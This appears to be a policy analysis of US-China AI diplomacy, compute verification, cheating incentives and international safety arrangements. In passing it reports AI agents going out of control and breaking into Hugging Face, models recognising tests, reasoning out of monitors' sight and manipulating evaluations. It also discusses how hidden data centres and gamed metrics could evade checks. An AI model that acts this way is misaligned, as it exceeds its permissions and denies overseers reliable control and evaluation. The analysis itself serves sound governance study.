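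An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. In July, OpenAI agents went out of control and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning could have prevented retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

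The American government also set a limit on where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A common minimum standard with an international body to certify each state would probably count as global governance.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

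Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint agreement. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

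American accounts went further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. He said both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither rule appears in Xinhua's account.

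*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese account does not mention one.

Even a precise military rule would leave the race to build frontier AI largely unchanged, because it would restrict how armies use AI, not how quickly labs develop it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

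### Trump and Xi on slowing down

Trump has rejected a slowdown. Two days after Amodei called for one in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

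Xi's position is less clear. He has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation on safety, but he does not appear to have endorsed any limit on the pace of development. Forlini writes that both presidents rejected a slowdown, citing Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman who condemned "fear-mongering" about AI. But Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so his remark is weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

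Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The United States could test this by offering to pause if China does too, but neither government appears to have made such an offer. Trump also objects because he wants the United States to win, and China's consent would not remove that objection.

Experts on the two countries expect slow progress. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the governments had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models to test and how. Samm Sacks is more hopeful in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). She thinks a formal agreement may be almost impossible for now, but that the presidents could make later work possible just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Xi has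 come close to acknowledging this.

### How Chinese sources see the slowdown

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September in China's state-run Global Times, says that American companies' real motive for seeking a slowdown is to maintain their dominance of the market. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that they wanted to turn a short lead into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that safety tests and audits would slow later entrants more than established firms.

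The newspaper's main evidence was Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of the company's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also recently arranged to buy huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. The *Global Times* saw no sign that the company had slowed its own work.

Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next training run weakens this last charge. The suspicion about the American lead is harder to dismiss, because Amodei openly wants to preserve that lead. In the same essay, he asks China to cooperate in slowing down and calls for continued chip controls against China and stronger measures against distillation. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that the proposal would hold China back more than the United States.

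Some Chinese sources also acknowledge the danger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for China and the United States to cooperate on AI.

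A Chinese official can hold both views, believing that AI might escape human control and that the American remedy is designed to keep China behind. China would have more reason to consider a limit if the limit also visibly slowed American labs and the United States did not combine it with tighter chip controls.

### Which steps bind anyone

| Step in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | the two governments exchange views |
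| incident channel, September | the two governments set up a channel, with no published duty to report anything |
| tighter American chip controls, November | companies must obey, but China has agreed to nothing |
| understanding on military AI, November | no published text or means of enforcement |

No agreement between the United States and China requires a developer to test a model, delay one or admit an inspector. The chip controls have legal force, but one side imposed them on the other. The officials who meet in the new talks could later negotiate something stronger. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

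No government outside the European Union, whose members share the AI Act, appears to have endorsed binding common minimum rules for frontier AI. The closest Chinese proposal that the Center for American Progress mentions is for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. No government appears to have endorsed a joint project with its rivals to build frontier AI.

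Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce there. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

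## Which arrangement costs less, and which can be trusted to hold

A government that slows its own developers under an agreement relies on the other governments to slow theirs. Relying on them is sound only if cheating would leave them worse off than complying. That depends on what a government could gain by cheating, what it would lose if caught, and whether anyone would catch it in time.

### When cheating pays

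Suppose a state secretly trains a model that the agreement forbids. If it finishes before the others can respond, it gains *G*. If they respond in time, it loses *L* through sanctions, lost trade and the end of the agreement. Let *p* be the chance that they respond in time. Cheating does not pay if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

The others respond in time only if discovery and response together take less than the breakout time, so *p* depends on how many months they have to notice. Assume a gain of 100 points, a loss of 20 and a response that takes three months. If the breakout time is nine months, the others must discover the breach within six. Inspectors with a 20 per cent chance of noticing it each month would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. The cheat could then expect

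0.26 × 100 − 0.74 × 20 ≈ 11 points,

so cheating would pay.

| Breakout time | Chance of discovery each month | Chance of a response in time | Expected result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 20% | 74% | +11 |
| 9 months | 30% | 88% | −6 |
| 6 months | 30% | 66% | +21 |
| 6 months | 50% | 88% | −5 |

A 30 per cent monthly chance of detection deters cheating that takes nine months but not cheating that takes six. Anything that lets a state build a dangerous model faster therefore weakens an agreement, even if the inspectors are as good as before.

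The gain in this example is five times the loss, so the others need a chance of more than 83 per cent of stopping the cheat. If the gain were 10 points, a chance of just over one in three would be enough. An agreement that protects sales is much easier to enforce than one that protects strategic position, because a state gains far less by breaking it.

Repeated dealings can deter rivals from cheating without large penalties, but only if the dealings continue after someone cheats. In the earlier game between two developers, each gets 3 points a round if both are careful and 1 if both go fast, while one that goes fast alone gets 4. Suppose each side values a round at 90 per cent of the one before. Staying careful for ever is then worth 30 points, while cheating once and racing from then on is worth only 13. But if cheating also has a one-in-four chance of ending the race with a decisive advantage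 worth 100 points, cheating is worth about 36, and the prospect of future cooperation no longer deters it. Cold War arms control was easier in this respect, since each side had thousands of warheads and a few hidden missiles would not have given either a decisive advantage.

The United States and China would also need different levels of inspection. The United States is some months ahead and has about seven times as much computing power, so it could probably break out sooner, leaving China less time to detect cheating. China could reasonably ask to inspect American labs more closely than it let Americans inspect its own, which would be hard for an American president to accept.

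### What inspectors can check

Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement begin with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure monitored chips do only permitted work.

New chips are the easiest to track. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC does nearly all the manufacturing. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, they could stop production.

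Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for very large sites.

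Satellite images help identify large data centres by their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that stand out on a building of its size. One program for sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Small data centres are also hard to spot in electricity records because they use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

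These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might find some of these sites, but an agreement can't guarantee that they will.

Inspectors can check much more inside a declared data centre, where they can watch the machines, measure their power use and compare both with the records of a training run. They can also rerun part of the work on equipment they trust and see whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists three claims that verification tools might eventually prove without a lab having to reveal its model weights: that chips are running models and not training them, that a lab is using a particular approved model,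 and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds these tools, is testing a version on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its equipment and publishing the results, including failures.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| chip counts | how many chips exist and who bought them | good commercial estimates, but no treaty register |
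| satellite images and power records | where large data centres are | usable above about 10 megawatts, unless someone hides the site |
| checks on exported chips | where the chips are, who uses them and for what | could be working in about a year |
| on-site inspectors | what a lab is training and how it uses its models | outside evaluators have worked inside American labs, but not for a foreign government |
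| reruns of recorded work | whether a training run was what the lab declared | small pilots |
| limits on research | whether staff are developing forbidden methods | early research |

The one-year estimate for exported chips comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald designed their checks for American export controls but think they could later help to monitor an international agreement. Export controls therefore give Washington a reason to pay for some of the equipment before any agreement exists. IFP also proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop these tools and build one fully verifiable data centre.

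Chinese and American specialists have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight, technical proof and the infrastructure that AI runs on. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and still need testing. A method that only one side has designed and tested is of limited use, because the other side may suspect that it collects secrets or hides violations.

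The researcher Mauricio Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), takes the most optimistic view. Baker argues that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the problems that nuclear arms control successfully managed. Nuclear inspectors also combine several methods, including material accounts, site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. But the computation needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb.

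### Better algorithms make cheating easier to hide

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Sam McCandlish, both Anthropic co-founders, reported on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent progress. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心 (2026) writes that a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

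This is awkward for any agreement that limits computation. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two of them set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, more than ten times the computation used to train most of this year's Claude models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to decide which models count as frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed since June that this figure be lowered to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

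The disclosure also makes hidden data centres more dangerous. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A site with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in nine or ten months, and one with 100,000 would take about a month. A determined government might be able to conceal sites of these sizes. It would also need Anthropic's methods, or equally good ones, to get as much from that computation.

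A lower limit would cover dangerous models that a higher one would allow, but it would be harder to enforce. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break that limit in about three days. To ensure that a violation took at least a year, inspectors would have to find every site with more than about 80 of these chips, and a site of that size is almost invisible from outside.

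*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that rely on checking computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. Nesov guessed that the Fable and Mythos models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that even with the newest methods a developer would need about 10²⁶ to match the original Fable 5. If Nesov is right, limits on computation still restrain the best models, but would not do so for long. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, matching today's 10²⁶ model will take only 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years.

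Kaplan thinks computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run experiments and produce training data. An agreement could therefore limit a lab's total computation instead of the size of each run. This would also slow the search for better algorithms, but it would restrict the computation the lab uses to serve customers unless inspectors could distinguish it from computation used for research.

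States could try to limit the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. Research is harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers and need electricity, because someone can simply remember an idea for a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check such limits, but acknowledges that publishing these methods could also help people evade the limits.

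### Whether to measure prediction instead

If counting operations no longer works well, an agreement could instead limit what a model can do. Altman and Brockman's proposal for capability limits relies on a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward in November. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures its prediction errors, so a lower loss means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

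The measure is useful because it gives a single number, keeps changing after models reach the top score on ordinary tests, and is available before the later stages of training. Kaplan uses it to forecast how strong a model will be, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions. 机器之心's figures for OpenAI's own models show this clearly. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

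| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily make the number look worse than it should. They could change how they finish pretraining, or train partly for some other task, without much harming the final product. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the lab would lose almost nothing. Faking a low score on a general capability test would hurt the lab more, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

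Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated alignment tests. Misconduct scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

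Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that labs could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and labs could improve the rule later.

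They raise another problem that matters even more between states. While a limit holds, researchers keep finding better algorithms that their labs are not allowed to use fully. A lab that broke the limit could apply all of them at once and catch up quickly. In the cheating example, each month that the limit holds shortens the breakout time. The honest side would have unused algorithms too, so it could also respond faster once it learned of the breach. This makes it more important to discover a breach early.

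Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add general tests of capability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A lab might also have to wait some days after training a new model before using it for research, so that evaluators could examine it. Amodo's tools could help with this, since they are partly meant to prove which model a lab is using. But capability tests cannot simply replace limits on computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

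Tests also work only on models that inspectors get to see. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing behaviour, distinguishes evidence about the infrastructure around a model, such as inspections and computing records, from evidence about the model itself. An agreement between rivals would need both.

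### A pact for states that do not trust each other

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, thinks the United States and China can cooperate without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that they should agree in advance on warning signs and on what each side must do when one appears, rather than negotiate how fast AI may develop in general.

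The signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, or an unusual jump in chip use. If they showed a dangerous ability developing faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before it arrived. The two governments would only have to agree that neither wants to lose control of its systems, and could still disagree about privacy, censorship or military AI.

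This is easier to sign than a permanent limit on the speed of development, because each side can hope it will never have to slow down. It may be harder to carry out. Most of the signs would first appear inside a lab, where the other government could not see them, and a lab close to a breakthrough would have good reason to understate its progress. Each sign needs a numerical threshold and someone both sides trust to measure it.

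Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is rational, which is the same condition as in the cheating example. Wagman's pact therefore requires inspection, even though it doesn't require the states to trust each other. At present nobody can inspect Chinese labs for the United States or American labs for China.

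A still narrower plan avoids the problem by not trying to limit the pace of AI development. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (UTS, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du propose that the two countries cooperate to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread to third countries. Neither side would need to slow down or share its models. Such an agreement would probably hold because neither side would gain much by breaking it, but developers would race as hard as before.

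### How much warning a state should give before leaving

A state can also leave an agreement openly, and Finke recommends that it give four months' notice. The period is based on how long a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, would need to build a data centre once it had enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. The shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest frontier data centre built so far took only about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to resume development by the time the outside country was ready.

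Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three. A short notice period makes joining less risky, because a member can leave quickly if an outsider starts to overtake it. It also gives the remaining members some warning. If they need three months to respond, they can be ready a month before the departing state is free to act.

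That holds only if the limits and inspections stay in force until the last day. Otherwise a departing state could spend the four months training. The figure also depends on construction times, and an outsider that took over an existing data centre would need much less than four months. A notice period mainly gives an honest government with doubts a legal way to leave. It does nothing to stop a state that would rather cheat.

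### How well each remedy would hold

Mutual recognition is the easiest arrangement to trust. A government that approved an unsafe model would gain some sales for one of its companies, but its partners could stop accepting its certificates as soon as they found out. They could also buy the model and test it themselves. Late discovery is usually tolerable because selling an unsafe model for a few months doesn't give anyone lasting dominance, but open-weight models are an exception because nobody can recall them. Mutual recognition holds because it requires so little of governments, and it doesn't cover unreleased models.

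Under a multinational floor, states promise to apply the same rules to products and to limit what labs train in private. The first promise is nearly as easy to keep as mutual recognition, because the products are on sale and the gain from cheating is modest. The second is much harder to keep, because the gain may be enormous, a hidden site may escape notice for months, and better algorithms keep shortening the breakout time. Chip tracking, inspectors and protection for whistleblowers could together make discovery likely, but nobody has tried them against a government determined to cheat.

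Whether minimum rules hold also depends on how the other side can respond to cheating. Cutting off a cheating state's supply of new chips does little if it already has enough to finish the system it is building. The other side might have to resume its own development, which takes time unless it has kept its staff and data centres ready. Staying ready makes the rules more credible, but it also means that both sides could abandon them quickly.

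In a joint project, scientists from several countries would work side by side, so a secret change to the training plan would be hard to hide from all of them. They would also notice if one member quietly recalled its best researchers. Scher and colleagues list monitoring where researchers work among their methods for finding secret projects, and shared staff would provide much of this information at no extra cost. But a member that launched a secret project at home could use what its staff had learned to start level with the joint one, so breakout would come sooner even though the others would discover the project earlier. The limit on development outside the joint project would still need its own inspectors.

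Seizure by the host is a different danger, and inspection does not help with it. If soldiers took over the data centres, everyone would know within hours, but the other members' response would come far too late. The host would have the model, the chips and probably many of the staff, so its breakout time could be a few weeks. The other members would have closed their own frontier labs and might need a year to rebuild them.

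Shares give a partner little protection. In the 1970s Iran invested in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France, in return for a tenth of the output. The two governments quarrelled after the Iranian revolution in 1979, and Iran never received any of the uranium. The members of an AI project would need physical safeguards, such as data centres in several countries and weights that no single state could unlock. If half the chips were abroad and the weights were useless without the other members' keys, a host that seized the project would gain much less. It would still have half the chips and the knowledge of any staff who stayed, so the safeguards would lengthen the breakout time but not remove the danger.

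### What delay costs, counted in months

Suppose that each new frontier model must pass three months of tests before its developer starts training the next one, and that the United States begins with a seven-month lead over China. Suppose also that merging several labs into a joint project delays their work by six months while staff move and engineers combine the labs' systems.

| Arrangement | Delay for American labs | Delay for Chinese labs | American lead afterwards |
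|---|---|---|---|
| national floor, one model | 3 months | none | 4 months |
| national floor, three models | 9 months | none | China leads by 2 months |
| multinational floor, three models | 9 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| joint project of allies, one model | 9 months | none | China leads by 2 months |
| joint project with China, one model | 9 months | 9 months | no separate lead |

If minimum safety rules delay AI development by nine months, the United States loses its lead over China when the rules apply only to American developers, but keeps it when they delay Chinese developers equally.

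The figures for a national floor are pessimistic because Chinese labs learn partly from American models, so an American delay would slow them too. If American labs could train the next model while testing the last, their lead would fall to four months and stay there. The figures for an allied project leave out the gains from pooling the allies' chips and researchers. If pooling let the project advance 50% faster than China, it would catch up after four months and regain a seven-month lead after 18 months. During the first four months, the project would be under pressure to skip its own tests.

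With China in the project, the remaining competitors would be in other countries. If the nearest were two years behind, a nine-month delay would still leave the project 15 months ahead.

Mutual recognition is not in the table because it requires no tests. If two countries each required three months of testing, one after the other, recognition would cut the wait to sell in both from six months to three. It would not affect how soon a lab could train its next model.

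### Compliance and inspection

Compliance costs little compared with delay. Testing and paperwork should take a small fraction of a frontier model's budget, and mutual recognition could reduce that cost further, as it has saved chemical companies hundreds of millions of euros a year. Governments would have to spend more on their own experts. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing body. A large state could easily afford that, but it would be a lot for a small one.

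Nuclear inspections give an idea of what a global inspectorate might cost. In the early 2020s the IAEA spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over €110,000 per site. The number of large data centres is similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount even then.

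AI inspectors would have to be present much more often than nuclear inspectors, because a lab can start a forbidden run on any day. Ten full-time inspectors at each of 1,000 sites, at €200,000 a person, would cost €2 billion a year. That is more than 13 times the nuclear figure, but only about 2 per cent of the $100 billion that Anthropic planned to raise in its share sale. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop governments from inspecting.

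A joint project with a monopoly would have fewer legal sites to inspect, perhaps a few dozen, but inspectors would still have to search for secret ones.

### Secrets and independence

The information inspectors might learn is a much greater obstacle than their salaries. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access this autumn to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

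Anthropic had chosen to admit METR, an American nonprofit. A Chinese inspector would be far less welcome. If algorithms now drive much of the progress in AI, the training code is among the most valuable things in a lab, and it is also what an inspector would most want to read. Tools that prove a narrow claim without revealing the code would make inspection far easier to accept, which is a good reason to fund them now.

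Mutual recognition exposes the least information, since governments mostly exchange test results. Common minimum rules that cover training expose more, though states can limit this by using national inspectors for routine work. A joint project would share nearly everything among its members, and some of it would probably leak beyond them. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took home centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb.

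The arrangements rank in the same order by how much independence a state loses. A state that recognises another's tests can stop doing so and use its own. Under common minimum rules, a state keeps its developers but can no longer decide alone how fast they go. In a joint project, it gives up separate frontier development, so if the project fails or a partner seizes it, the state has no programme of its own to fall back on.

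### Setting it up

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the nearest thing to a joint project among today's great powers. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed the idea in 1985, but the members did not sign the final agreement until 2006. They expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion and to be switched on in 2016. The current plan is to begin research in 2034, and the cost has risen to more than €20 billion.

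ITER shows that rivals can share a laboratory for decades, through wars and sanctions. It also shows that political compromise can be expensive, because each member wanted its own industry to build some of the parts, which then had to fit together on site. An AI project would not have to invent its main machine, and companies can build a data centre in months. But it might still spend years on the questions that delayed ITER before construction began, such as where to build it and who pays. Even a two-year negotiation would be long compared with the American lead.

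Common minimum rules also need a treaty, but each state can use its existing regulators, and developers can keep working while governments negotiate. Mutual recognition of test results could begin soonest, because the AI institutes already test models together. The table compares the three remedies on all six costs and on credibility.

| | Multinational floor | Mutual recognition | Joint project |
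|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | equal for all members | shorter wait before sale abroad | months to merge, then equal for all members |
| Compliance | small share of development cost | lowest | small |
| Inspection | cheap for products, expensive for training | cheap | few legal sites, but a search for secret ones |
| Exposed secrets | moderate | few | nearly all, among members |
| Lost independence | moderate | little | greatest |
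| Set-up | probably years for limits on training | could begin with test results now | probably the longest |
| Gain from cheating | small for products, possibly decisive for training | small | possibly decisive |
| Discovery and response before breakout | likely for products, doubtful for hidden training | rarely needed, because it covers only sales | likely inside the project, doubtful outside it, and too late if the host seizes it |
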